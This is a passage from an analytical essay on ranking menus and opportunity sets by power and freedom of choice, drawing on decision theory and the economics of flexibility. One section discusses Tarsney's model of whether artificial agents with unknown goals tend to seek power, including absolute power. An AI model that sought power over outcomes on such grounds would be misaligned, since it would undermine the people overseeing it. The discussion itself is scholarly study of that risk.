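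An axiom called *dominance consistency* links the ranking of menus to the incomplete ranking of lotteries. Adding a lottery to a menu must improve the menu unless the person can already get something at least as good, according to the incomplete ranking, by randomizing over the menu. Koida proves that, given this axiom, some basic conditions and a form of independence for either ranking, the same set of tastes explains both rankings. The person can't compare two lotteries when their order depends on which of these tastes is used, and wants flexibility for the same reason.

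Dominance consistency rules out some sets of possible tastes. Suppose there are only two possible tastes, one for steak and one for chicken. Under each, the favourite is worth 1, the other meat is worth 0, and soup is worth 0.6. No random choice between steak and chicken is as good as soup under both tastes, since it would need to give at least a 60% chance of each. Dominance consistency therefore requires that adding soup improve a menu of steak and chicken. But soup isn't the favourite under either taste, so it adds nothing. Koida's theorem avoids this conflict by requiring the set of tastes to be convex, so that a person with these two tastes could also have one in between, under which soup is best. If every expected-utility taste is possible, as in the containment result, the set is already convex.

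Koida also shows how the unanimity ranking of lotteries differs from the ranking of one-item menus. Suppose lottery α is worth 2 under one taste and 0 under another, while β is worth 0 and 1. With equal weights, the menu containing only α ranks above the menu containing only β, although the two tastes rank α and β in opposite orders. If both tastes rank the lotteries the same way, the one-item menus must rank that way too.

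The incomplete ranking of lotteries determines the tastes but not their weights, so it doesn't determine the complete ranking of menus, although Koida says it does. With two prizes and both tastes possible, dominance consistency only requires that a menu improve whenever its interval grows. The formula a·h + b·(1 − l) has this property for any positive a and b, so people with the same incomplete ranking can rank [0, 0.5] and [0.25, 0.75] differently.

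Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, start with an incomplete ranking of menus and ask what happens if a person completes it by leaving options open when in doubt. If they can't compare menus A and B, their choices treat the merged menu as at least as good as either. Under independence and continuity, even slight indecision then forces the person to value flexibility everywhere, so they can never choose to remove an option to avoid temptation. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) points out that the original incomplete ranking can't place a menu strictly above one that contains it either. This gives people a reason to accept monotonicity even if they haven't weighed their tastes against each other. But the rule only favors having both menus available, so it doesn't help them choose between A and B.

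### Agents with unknown goals

Tarsney uses containment to ask whether we should expect artificial agents to seek power when we know nothing about their goals. The decision trees are finite and have at least three possible outcomes. Agents can randomize between plans, so the set of lotteries available from any point is already convex. Therefore, if the set available from one point contains the set available from another, the first point is at least as powerful under the unanimity ranking.

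Each agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. Tarsney doesn't choose a single distribution to draw it from, but allows any that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping the utilities of different outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, so the distribution doesn't favour any outcome in advance.
- Regularity: every region of utility functions with positive volume has some chance of containing the agent's own.
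- Non-uniformity: the agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney calls a ranking of positions *instrumentally convergent* if, under every distribution of this kind, agents tend to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. Convergence has three strengths. Agents may be at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, more likely to choose it, or certain to choose it (apart from cases with zero probability). Tarsney then tests four definitions of power.

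| X is more powerful than Y if X's set of lotteries | An agent choosing between X and Y is |
|---|---|
| Contains Y's set and something more | More likely to choose X, but not certain to |
| Contains Y's set in its interior | Certain to choose X |
| Contains Y's set and something more, after we relabel Y's outcomes | At least as likely to choose X |
| Contains Y's set in its interior, after we relabel Y's outcomes | More likely to choose X, but not certain to |

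If X's set of lotteries contains Y's, an agent whose favourite lottery is available in both positions is indifferent and chooses at random. But if X offers a lottery that Y doesn't, some utility function ranks it above everything in Y, by the same argument as in the containment proof. Slightly different utility functions do too, so by regularity the agent strictly prefers X with positive probability. If Y's set lies in the interior of X's, every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes strictly prefers X, because it can take its favourite lottery from Y and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

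Containment covers several things often described as useful for almost any goal. A living agent that could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing has every lottery the dead one has. Free information can't shrink the set either, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money or energy might expand the set in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this requires considerable idealization. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so real agents will rarely if ever face positions that containment can rank.

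The definitions that allow relabelling rank more positions than containment does. Containment does not rank someone who can only bring about steak against someone who can only bring about chicken, but the two are equally powerful if we may swap the names of the dishes. This is reasonable if we know nothing about anyone's goals, but it assumes that goals are distributed symmetrically, which is false for the diner who will want steak nine evenings in ten.

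Even with symmetry, having more lotteries after relabelling doesn't always make a position more attractive. In Tarsney's example, position Y offers only one lottery, which gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Position X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, Y's lottery becomes one of the two in X, so X is more powerful by the third definition. But agents who prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 choose Y, and those with the opposite preference choose X. The two positions are therefore equally popular, because X's additional lottery helps only agents who would have chosen X anyway.

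### Vetoing the worst or boosting the best

None of the four definitions ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no instrumentally convergent ranking can. The proof needs only two positions. With three outcomes, they are:

- Veto: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other two then have a probability of 1/2 each.
- Boost: the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 3/5, and the other two have a probability of 1/5 each.

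Suppose an agent's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 1 and 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one. Veto gives this agent an expected utility of 1, and boost gives it 0.8. If the utilities are instead 1, 0 and 0, veto gives 0.5 and boost gives 0.6. An agent that is easy to please therefore wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome.

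A distribution containing only one of these two kinds of agent isn't regular, but we can make it regular by mixing in a tiny probability of every other utility function. This gives us one permitted distribution under which almost all agents choose veto and another under which almost all choose boost. A ranking that places either position higher is wrong about most agents under one of these distributions. A ranking that calls the positions equal also fails, because agents would then have to be equally likely to choose either. The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is transitive.

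If an agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0 and its middle one m, then veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and boost is worth (3 + m)/5, so the agent prefers veto exactly when m is above 1/3. If we drew the three utilities independently and uniformly, m would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and two-thirds of agents would choose veto. Symmetry alone doesn't determine the distribution of m, so this prediction requires a further assumption about goals.

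Tarsney considers one complete measure of power, which takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages the results. This gives veto about 0.69 and boost 0.65. The formula is additive. It treats each set of outcomes as a goal, worth 1 if the final outcome is in the set and 0 otherwise, and weights all goals equally. But its ranking of veto above boost would be wrong about a population of agents that are hard to please. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles alone must either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents will choose.

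### Absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that might gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The set of lotteries available to an agent with absolute power contains every other set, so no goal ranks any other position higher. Tarsney's everyday example is a group of friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. Since they happen to want the same toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza without taking anything away from the others.

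Real agents could at most come close to absolute power, and containment then no longer guarantees the result. The interval [0.01, 0.99] is nearly as large as possible, but it doesn't contain [0, 0.5], because it gives the chicken lover a 99% chance of chicken and [0, 0.5] gives certainty. Moving from [0, 0.5] to [0.01, 0.99] loses the chicken lover 0.01 and gains the steak lover 0.49, so [0.01, 0.99] ranks higher whenever the steak lovers' share is above 2%.

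Tarsney argues that expected utility changes smoothly with the set of available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. This is right about how much agents stand to gain or lose. Tarsney also says that the probability of choosing a position changes smoothly, but it can jump if many agents start out indifferent. For example, chicken lovers are indifferent between [0, 0.5] and absolute power, but all of them would choose [0, 0.5] over [0.01, 0.99], because the latter would leave them slightly worse off.

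For predicting behaviour, it therefore matters whether an agent has a realistic chance of nearly absolute power. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little help in understanding agents in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for nearly that much power, and where seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that something can help with many goals without agents pursuing it no matter what they must sacrifice. Thorstad could use money for many things but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Tarsney's model leaves out any aversion to seeking power as such, which could make its predictions wrong. This matters less for measuring power, since an office is no less powerful when someone refuses it on principle.

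### Coherent but incomplete

The second step of the inference from general power to a goal distribution assumes that any coherent ranking of positions obeys the axioms of the menu-choice theorems. The unanimity ranking violates one of these axioms, completeness, but it is transitive and monotone. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two menus with a third never changes which menu each taste favours. And it satisfies Koida's form of continuity, in which "at least as good" is preserved in limits. So it could be incoherent only because it leaves some positions unranked.

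It isn't obvious why that should count as incoherence. The chicken lover and the steak lover disagree about [0, 0.5] and [0.25, 0.75], and a person who refuses to call either menu more powerful is describing that disagreement accurately. Completeness can even rule out a property that seems reasonable for power. If A is at least as powerful as B and at least as powerful as C, we might expect it to be at least as powerful as B and C merged, since the holder will pick only one option in the end. The unanimity ranking has this property, but a complete and monotone ranking of finite menus can have it only by judging every menu by a single taste. (If A is at least as good as B, then A is also at least as good as A and B merged, which is the extension robustness that Kreps showed to imply a single taste.)

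Arrow's demand for a complete ordering is more persuasive when someone must choose between two positions. But they can choose without claiming that the position they take is more powerful. They may know which one suits their own goal, or pick a position arbitrarily. The models of Koida and of Pejsachowicz and Toussaert both separate a person's complete choices from the incomplete judgments behind them.

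The unanimity ranking doesn't require anyone to assign probabilities to goals, or to think one goal more likely or more important than another. A defender of the inference could reply that it still involves weights, because it places A at least as high as B exactly when every possible weighting does. That is true, but the ranking uses every weighting and so doesn't require choosing among them. It does presuppose a list of outcomes and that people maximize expected utility. If we restrict the goals to those a sane person might have, it also presupposes a judgment about which goals those are.

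Without weights, many questions about power have no answer. A large fortune and a cabinet seat each let their holder do things that the other doesn't, so the unanimity ranking doesn't place either above the other. Anyone who claims that the seat confers more power has to say more about the goals it serves, but in an additive formula they might only need to say that changing the law deserves at least a fifth of the total weight. They could leave the other weights unspecified.

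## Complete rankings that no goal distribution represents

The unanimity ranking avoids weighing goals by leaving many positions unranked. But some rankings compare every pair of positions and still have no additive formula with positive weights on goals. Each breaks ordinal submodularity, independence or monotonicity. Such a ranking undermines the inference from general power to a goal distribution only if it is a reasonable way to compare power, so we need to assess the case for each axiom.

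### An antidote for every poison

A clinic can stock antidotes to three poisons, a, b and c. The next patient may have swallowed any one of them, and the director considers the clinic prepared only if it can treat all three. So all menus of one or two antidotes tie, and the menu of all three ranks above them.

The ranking is complete, transitive and monotone, but it violates ordinal submodularity: adding b to {a} gains nothing, while adding b to {a, c} gives the complete set, which ranks higher. By Kreps's theorem, no additive formula with positive weights reproduces the ranking, and neither does any other strictly increasing aggregator.

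We can reproduce it by treating each poison as a goal, under which the right antidote is worth 1 and the others 0, and valuing each menu by the goal it serves worst:

V(A) = min max U(b, s), where the minimum runs over the goals s and the maximum over the options b in A.

| Menu | Best if the poison is a | Best if it is b | Best if it is c | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
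| {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two goals wouldn't be enough, because a menu containing only the best option for each goal would have at most two items and be as good as the full menu.

An additive formula exists if we allow tastes to be subtracted, and the method of Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique leads to one. The formula counts the poisons the clinic can treat, then subtracts 1 for each pair of poisons of which it can treat at least one. A single antidote gets 1 − 2 = −1, two get 2 − 3 = −1, and all three get 3 − 3 = 0. These scores give the right order, but the formula describes a director who sees being able to treat at least one of a and b as a drawback, which is nothing like how the director actually reasons.

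### Every monotone ranking as a worst case

In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon (2018) prove that every monotone ranking with a numerical score has a worst-case formula, and that the formula can match any scores that fit the ranking. For finite menus, we can show this by defining one taste for each menu. Let V be any scores that fit the ranking, and let X be the menu of all options. Under the taste for menu B, every option in B is worth V(B) and every other option is worth V(X).

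Now take any menu A. If A lies within B, its best option under B's taste is worth V(B), which is at least V(A) by monotonicity. If A contains something outside B, its best option under B's taste is worth V(X), which is also at least V(A). Under A's own taste, its best option is worth exactly V(A), so the lowest of these values is V(A).

In *Convex Preferences*, Richter and Rubinstein (2017) prove the result for rankings in which adding any option makes a menu strictly better. They treat it as one case of a general theory about judging things by their worst score on several criteria, such as a job candidate's research, teaching and charm.

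The theorem also covers rankings that satisfy all of Kreps's axioms. For the steak and chicken diner, the construction replaces the two tastes and their probabilities with these three tastes:

| Taste | Steak | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| For the menu of steak | 0.9 | 1 |
| For the menu of chicken | 1 | 0.1 |
| For the menu of both | 1 | 1 |

The worst cases for steak alone, chicken alone and both together are 0.9, 0.1 and 1, the same values as before. Gorno and Natenzon describe someone who ranks menus this way as extremely pessimistic about their own future tastes. So the same ranking fits both a person who weighs two tastes by their probability and a pessimist who uses no probabilities. Anyone who reads a goal distribution into the additive formula has to explain why that formula describes the person better than the pessimistic formula.

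The pessimist still has to compare how well a menu serves different goals in order to find the worst-served one. If we doubled the utilities under one goal, a different goal might become the worst case, and the ranking could change.

### Options that help only in combination

The most obvious objection to ordinal submodularity is that some things are useful only together, like a corkscrew and a bottle of wine, so the axiom fails when we rank sets of supplies.

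But supplies aren't a menu if their owner can use several of them at once. If we list the outcomes the owner could bring about, the corkscrew by itself adds nothing to the list, but having both adds a glass of wine. The ranking of these lists can satisfy the axiom even though the ranking of supplies doesn't. Money, votes and allies also work in combination, so we shouldn't expect the axioms to hold for lists of resources. We have to describe positions by outcomes or by complete plans, as Tarsney does.

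This doesn't help with the clinic, where each patient needs only one antidote. The case for the axiom there is that b lets the clinic save a patient it would otherwise lose, and a director who ties {a} with {a, b} ignores that patient. The director could be just as cautious without ignoring the patient by comparing menus first by the worst-served goal and breaking ties by the number of goals served. This gives the ranking by length, which satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. So does the ranking from any other tie-break that rewards serving one goal better and no goal worse, and Kreps's theorem then gives an additive formula for finite menus of definite options.

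A government might still want a strict guarantee. If it asks whether its army could repel each of three likely attackers, it may not care that the army could repel two of them. But a guarantee is a poor measure of general power unless we limit the list of goals. If we add a poison with no antidote, every clinic ties at 0. Every real position is useless for some goal, so a worst-case measure that counted every goal a person could have would rank all positions as equally powerful.

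### Guarantees and independence

Menus of lotteries allow less extreme guarantees, since a position can give every goal some chance of success. With two prizes, a worst-case measure assigns the interval [l, h] the smaller of h, the best available chance of the first prize, and 1 − l, the best available chance of the second. Dekel and colleagues mention the minimum as a potentially interesting aggregator that their weak representation allows but Kreps's requirements exclude.

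Suppose a caretaker government is designing a post whose holder will serve whichever of two parties wins the next election. Each party has a bill, and only one bill can pass. The government ranks posts by the lower of the two bills' chances of passing. For simplicity, each post allows only one plan.

| Post | Chance that the left's bill passes | Chance that the right's bill passes | Lower chance |
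|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Even chance of A or a post that can pass only the right's bill | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Even chance of B or a post that can pass only the right's bill | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A ranks above B, but the order reverses when we mix both with the same third post, so the ranking violates independence. Whether the coin falls before or after the holder acts can't explain the reversal, because the holder has no choice to make. The order reverses because the government is hedging between goals. In the mixture, the third post already covers the right's bill, so B complements it better than A does.

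We can defend independence by asking what happens after the toss. Suppose the government chooses the mixture with B, and the coin then puts the official in B. The third post is no longer possible, and the government ranks A above B, so it would want to swap B for A and abandon a plan that had allowed for this result. The government could reply that it promised each party an even chance and kept its promise, so it has no reason to swap.

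The reply is more convincing about fairness between the parties than about the official's power. We normally ask what someone can do in the position they hold, so the chance an official in B once had of another post is irrelevant. But someone designing a post for a successor they don't know has to evaluate it before anyone holds it, and it seems reasonable to want a guarantee made at that stage.

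The minimum is a weak representation, so the uniqueness theorem applies to it. We could identify the goals the government has in mind from a full ranking of menus of lotteries, but the ranking would not give those goals weights. Allowing negative weights would not help, because additive formulas with weights of either sign also require independence.

Ranking only menus of definite options would never expose such a violation. Gorno proves that any ranking of menus from a finite set extends to a ranking of menus of lotteries that satisfies independence and continuity, but warns that the extension may not satisfy further axioms. The extension of the clinic's ranking can't be monotone, because monotonicity and independence together imply ordinal submodularity, which the clinic's ranking violates.

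When applied to chances, the clinic's subtraction formula violates monotonicity, because adding a lottery to a menu can lower the menu's score. Suppose a menu contains two lotteries, one with an even chance of a or b and the other with an even chance of a or c. The best chance of getting each antidote is 1/2, which makes 1.5 in total. The best chance of getting one of a pair is 1 for a and b, 1 for a and c, and 1/2 for b and c, which makes 2.5 in total, so the menu scores 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. Adding a lottery with an even chance of b or c changes only the best chance for the pair b and c, which rises from 1/2 to 1, and the score falls to −1.5.

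A less pessimistic ranking uses a range of weights. In the last section, someone who gave steak between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight couldn't rank [0, 0.5] against [0.25, 0.75]. They could complete the ranking by giving each menu the lowest value it has under any weight in the range. That makes [0, 0.5] worth 0.7 and [0.25, 0.75] worth 0.75. This breaks independence too, because steak alone and chicken alone are each worth 0.4 while an even chance of the two is worth 0.5. The person does use goal weights, but no single set of them reproduces the ranking. (Channel capacity, which some AI researchers use to measure power, also violates independence.)

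### Tossing a coin between menus

Independence for menus relies on treating a coin toss between two menus as equivalent to a mixture of their items. Dekel and colleagues point out that Nehring's model in effect applies expected-utility theory to the coin tosses without this assumption.

Epstein and Seo (2009), in *Subjective states*, also study random menus, where chance decides which menu a person gets. They provide axioms for a range of hypotheses about later tastes and show a sense in which the ranking of random menus determines the set of tastes. Their model can describe one person as wanting more flexibility than another, or as more averse to "flexibility-risk".

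Rankings of random menus can show a concern for complete coverage that the ranking of ordinary menus does not. Suppose a second clinic director prefers more antidotes to fewer and evaluates random menus by their expected score. This director is indifferent between two antidotes for certain and a gamble that gives three antidotes with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. We can then score menus of one, two and three antidotes as 1, 2 and 4, since 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.

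Under these scores, the third antidote adds twice as much value as the second. When only the order of menus mattered, we could rescale the scores so that each antidote added less than the one before, but now the size of the gaps also affects which random menus the director prefers. In a sum of best utilities, an option never adds more to a menu than to a smaller menu contained in it, so no additive formula with positive weights gives these scores. The director's ranking of ordinary menus still satisfies both of Kreps's axioms.

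The director gives every antidote some value, but thinks being able to treat every patient is worth more than the sum of those values. Someone could think the same about power, for instance if closing the last gap in a country's defences mattered more than closing the first. A defender of the additive formula would reply that the next patient has swallowed only one poison, so an antidote to b saves the same patients whatever else is in the cupboard. That reply is good if power is only a means to goals that will each come up with some probability, but weaker if we also value the assurance of being able to meet any goal for its own sake.

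### Temptation and negative weights

Monotonicity fails when someone would rather not have an option. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, study people who expect to be tempted when they choose. They use two utility functions. One, u, measures how good an option is from the person's point of view today, and the other, v, measures how tempting it will be. A menu x is worth

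V(x) = max (u + v) − max v, where both maxima run over the options in x.

At dinner, the diner picks the dish with the highest u + v, a compromise between judgment and craving. The cost of self-control is the temptation value v of the most tempting dish on the menu minus that of the chosen dish. Subtracting this cost from the u of the chosen dish gives the formula.

Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 1 and v = 3.

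| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cake | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Salad and cake | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With both on the menu, the diner still orders salad, but resisting the cake lowers the menu's value by 3. In Dekel and colleagues' terms, the formula is additive with two tastes. The taste u + v has a positive weight, and v has a negative weight because the diner wants the menu to satisfy their cravings as little as possible. Dividing the weights by their total can't turn them into probabilities, because one would still be negative.

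A complete, transitive and continuous ranking of menus of lotteries has this form exactly when it satisfies independence and *set betweenness*, the condition that combining two menus produces a menu ranked no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse. In an example from Dekel and colleagues that breaks set betweenness, one menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another has the same healthy snack and a salty one. The person may crave either sweet or salty food and doesn't know which.

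Suppose the healthy snack is worth 5, the two cravings are equally likely, and resisting a craved snack reduces that value by 2. Each original menu is worth 4, because it contains the craved snack only half the time. The merged menu always contains the craved snack, so it is worth 3, less than either original. We need two negative tastes to represent this, one for each craving. Kopylov (2009), in *Finite additive utility representations for preferences over menus*, shows how to find the number of positive and negative tastes from the ranking, and uses this to characterize temptation, perfectionism and other patterns.

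Temptation is a weak reason to give up monotonicity for power, because it doesn't show that gaining an ability makes someone less able. The diner with both dishes available can do everything the diner with only salad can do, though choosing salad has become unpleasant. Adding cake lowers the diner's welfare but not their power. Suppose instead that the cake has v = 5, so that the diner gives in and orders it. If they could have ordered salad by trying harder, they still had that power. If they couldn't, then salad was only nominally on the menu, and adding cake removed an option.

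### Regret and the effort of choosing

*Dynamic choice*, a lecture slide deck, compares three restaurants. The first serves pizza, pasta and salad, the second serves pizza and pasta, and the third serves only salad. Someone unsure of their future tastes might choose the first, and someone worried about temptation might choose the third. Someone who prefers unhealthy food but wants to avoid regret might choose the second, because there they can't regret passing up the salad.

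Regret can also come from having to choose too early. Suppose the steak and chicken diner has to order before knowing what they will want. They order steak, which is worth 0.9 on average. If chicken was also available, they regret their order on the one evening in ten when they want chicken. If that regret subtracts 0.5 from the evening's value, the menu with both dishes is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, less than steak alone. Again, adding the second dish makes the diner less happy without removing any of their options.

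Dekel and colleagues also mention that people may dislike large menus because they are harder to analyse. A longer menu may well be worse for a diner who can't help reading every page. It can't be worse for a diner who can stop reading at any time, but then independence may fail.

For example, suppose the diner can work out what they want before ordering, but doing so lowers their utility by 0.06. With steak and chicken available, thinking first gives 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, compared with 0.9 for ordering steak at once. Now mix the menu half and half with soup, which is always worth 0.5. Thinking helps only half as much, so it would give 0.69, compared with 0.7 for ordering the steak mixture at once. The diner therefore orders without thinking, and the mixed menu ties with the same mixture of steak alone and soup. Having both dishes was strictly better than having steak alone before mixing, but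 not afterwards.

The effort of choosing has more to do with power than regret does. A minister who inherits a thousand legal instruments, nine hundred of them obsolete, may fail to find the one that would work before a deadline. A predecessor who had only the hundred useful ones might have succeeded. If we want to know what a person with limited time can achieve, the extra instruments make the minister's position worse, though we could also say that the minister has more power and less skill at using it. A measure that took this effort into account would violate monotonicity if its menus listed instruments, but could satisfy it if they listed the results the minister could reliably obtain.

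### When having an option hurts

Strategic cases present the most serious challenge to monotonicity, because having an option may change what other people do. A shop clerk who knows the combination to the safe can do one more thing than a clerk who doesn't, but that extra option makes the first clerk worth threatening. The first clerk may then have to choose between handing over the money and getting hurt. Similarly, a negotiator with no authority to make concessions may get a better deal than one who can make them.

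We can defend monotonicity by describing each position by the outcomes its holder could bring about once others have reacted. The clerk who can't open the safe can guarantee a quiet evening, which the other clerk can't do if robbers would come. Neither position contains the other, so the axiom doesn't apply. This seems the right way to describe power over outcomes, because being able to open the safe can also change what other people do.

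But under this defence, we can no longer tell which of two positions contains the other from their job descriptions alone, because we also have to predict how everyone else would respond. And if we count every difference in circumstances as a difference in outcome, we can explain away any violation of monotonicity. Salad eaten within sight of a cake would be a different outcome from salad eaten with no cake in sight, so no menu would contain any other, and monotonicity would rule out no ranking.

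If we keep the simpler description and accept that options can hurt, negative weights may not be enough to represent the ranking. Dekel and colleagues show that, under independence, each taste always counts in favour of a menu or always counts against it. But a small army might protect a country while a large one provokes its neighbours to attack first. The ability to win battles would count in a menu's favour up to some point and against it beyond that, which no additive formula could represent, whatever the signs of its weights.

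## Counting options as a measure of freedom

Economists have studied counting the options on each menu as a way to measure freedom of choice without judging goals. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that ranking menus by their number of options is the only ranking that satisfies three axioms, none of which mentions preferences. They find each axiom plausible but call the resulting rule a "naive principle".

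### Three axioms that force a count

Pattanaik and Xu want to capture the value of having a choice, apart from anything the choice helps a person achieve. Their axioms are:

- No choice: any two menus with a single option tie.
- Some choice: a menu of two options ranks above either option alone.
- Additivity: if neither of two menus contains some option, adding it to both preserves their order. Removing an option that both contain also preserves it.

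Pattanaik and Xu's third axiom, which they call independence, is about adding options to menus, not mixing lotteries. The philosopher Patrick Suppes uses nearly the same condition and calls it additivity (Suppes (1987), in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*).

We can prove the theorem by swapping options. The menus {a} and {b} tie because neither offers a choice. They still tie if we add the same options to both, so {a, c} ties with {b, c}, and {a, c, d} ties with {b, c, d}. So replacing one option with another never changes a menu's rank. We can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size by replacing options one at a time, so all menus of the same size tie.

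Adding an option always raises a menu's rank, because {a, b} ranks above {a}, and we can add c, d and so on to both without changing their order. Any menu of five options therefore ranks above any menu of three, since three of the five options tie with the smaller menu and adding the other two raises the rank. We assumed that the ranking was transitive, but its completeness follows from the axioms.

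Foster weakens the axioms. If we require only that a second option never make a menu worse, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If we also drop the part of additivity about removing options, we can count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. For example, someone might think that four hospitals give a patient more freedom than three but that a fifth adds nothing. All these rankings treat options as interchangeable, and Foster concludes that this is mainly due to the first axiom.

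### The goals behind a count

With three options, we could simplify Kreps's construction to one taste for each option and still get the length of the menu. The same works for any number of options if we imagine, for each option x, a goal that only x satisfies:

Number of options in A = Σ max g(b, x),

where the sum runs over all options x, the maximum runs over the options b in A, and g(b, x) is 1 if b is x and 0 otherwise.

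Although the axioms don't mention goals, this additive representation gives every goal the same weight. Dividing the number of options in a menu by the total number of options gives the probability that the menu contains what a person wants, if they want exactly one option and are equally likely to want any of them.

Other distributions that treat the options alike also rank menus by their number of options. Foster notes that Arrow's 1995 measure of freedom as flexibility can reduce to counting when every ordering of the options is equally likely. Suppose there are three options, and an option is worth 3 points if ranked first, 2 if second and 1 if last. If all six orderings are equally likely, the best option on a menu is worth an average of 2 points when the menu has one option, 8/3 when it has two and 3 when it has all three.

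The goals don't have to be evenly distributed, though. Here is a lopsided distribution that also ranks menus by length:

| Goal | Probability | Worth of a | Worth of b | Worth of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferably a, otherwise b | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Preferably b, otherwise c | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only c | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either a or c | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each option alone is worth 1/2, each pair is worth 5/6, and the full menu is worth 1, yet a is twice as likely as c to be someone's only favourite. The best option is worth 1 and the worst 0 under every goal, so fixing the scale this way doesn't make the equal weights unique.

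Any ranking in which new options always make a menu strictly better satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. A person could rank menus by number of options and break ties alphabetically, and some set of goals would still fit that ranking. We therefore can't conclude from the formula that someone who counts options has judged all goals equally important.

### A red bus and a blue bus

Suppose the residents of a town can travel by train or by red bus, and the bus company paints half its buses blue. If we count the two colours separately, the residents now have three options, although nobody can get anywhere they couldn't before. If we weight single-option goals equally, the weight on travelling by bus rises from a half to two-thirds. So before we can weight goals equally, we have to decide which differences between options matter.

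The example also shows that the problem lies in additivity. It seems reasonable to say that the train alone and the red bus alone tie, since neither offers any choice. Additivity then requires the menus to remain tied when we add the blue bus to each, even though one now offers a train and a bus and the other offers two buses. The part of additivity that fails here is the part about adding options, which Foster regards as "fundamental to the notion of freedom".

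We could count kinds of options instead. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, describes a rule that Pattanaik and Xu published in 2000. We decide which pairs of options are similar, then sort each menu into the fewest groups in which every option is similar to every other, and count the groups. Here the buses form one group and the train another. If similarity divides all the options into separate kinds, this count also has an additive formula, with one goal for each kind, which any option of that kind satisfies.

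Similarity isn't always transitive. If two journeys are similar when they differ by at most 10 minutes, a 30-minute journey is similar to both a 20-minute journey and a 40-minute one, but those two aren't similar to each other.

| Journeys on the menu | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 |
| 20 and 30 minutes | 1 |
| 30 and 40 minutes | 1 |
| 20, 30 and 40 minutes | 2 |

Adding the 20-minute journey to a menu containing only the 30-minute journey leaves the number of groups unchanged, but adding it to the menu of 30- and 40-minute journeys increases the number by one. This violates ordinal submodularity, so no positive weights on goals can reproduce the ranking.

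The rule may measure variety well, since the three journeys are more varied than any two neighbouring ones. It is less convincing as a measure of power because, like the clinic director's ranking, it leaves out people whom a new option would help.

### Good options and reasonable preferences

Sen objects to counting options because a person's freedom also depends on how good the options are. If we measure freedom by counting options, three bad options give a person as much freedom as three great ones. Sen is interested in people's real freedom to be and do things that, in Foster's summary, they "value and have reason to value".

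Suppes finds a defence of counting in the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people should have more options, including some that nobody needs yet, because we can't predict which new ways of doing things will prove useful. This is a good reason not to ignore unpopular options, but it would justify weighting all options equally only if we knew equally little about each one. Foster similarly thinks counting makes sense when we can't tell good options from bad ones. When we know people's preferences, those who want to count options have to explain why we should ignore those preferences.

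We can keep additivity and give better options more weight. In one of Suppes's models, a menu is worth the sum of the utilities of its options. Suppes applies this to the choice between a life of luxury with few options and a modest life with many. If a luxurious life is worth 10 and each modest one is worth 1, a person who ranks menus this way would give up luxury for a choice of eleven modest lives. This is odd if we are measuring what they can achieve, since they will live only one of the eleven.

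Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, instead use the preferences that a reasonable person might have. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule of this kind. To compare menus A and B, we count the options in A that at least one reasonable person would like at least as much as every option in B. We then do the same for B against A, and the menu with the higher count offers more freedom. Under this rule, adding a good orange to a menu with one good apple increases freedom, but adding a rotten apple does not.

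The rule doesn't need probabilities, but its rankings can be cyclic. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a mango to an apple or an orange. Some prefer durian to mango, while others prefer an apple or an orange to durian.

- Mango alone beats apple and orange together, by one to zero.
- Apple and orange together beat durian alone, by two to one.
- Durian alone ties with mango alone, because each is somebody's favourite.

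So this rule isn't transitive, and the menu-choice theorems don't apply to it. We could instead score each menu by the number of its options that some reasonable person would like best on that menu. Ranking menus by this score would be transitive, but adding mango to apple and orange would lower the score from two to one, which violates monotonicity. The unanimity ranking is both transitive and monotonic when we restrict it to reasonable preferences, but it leaves some menus unranked.

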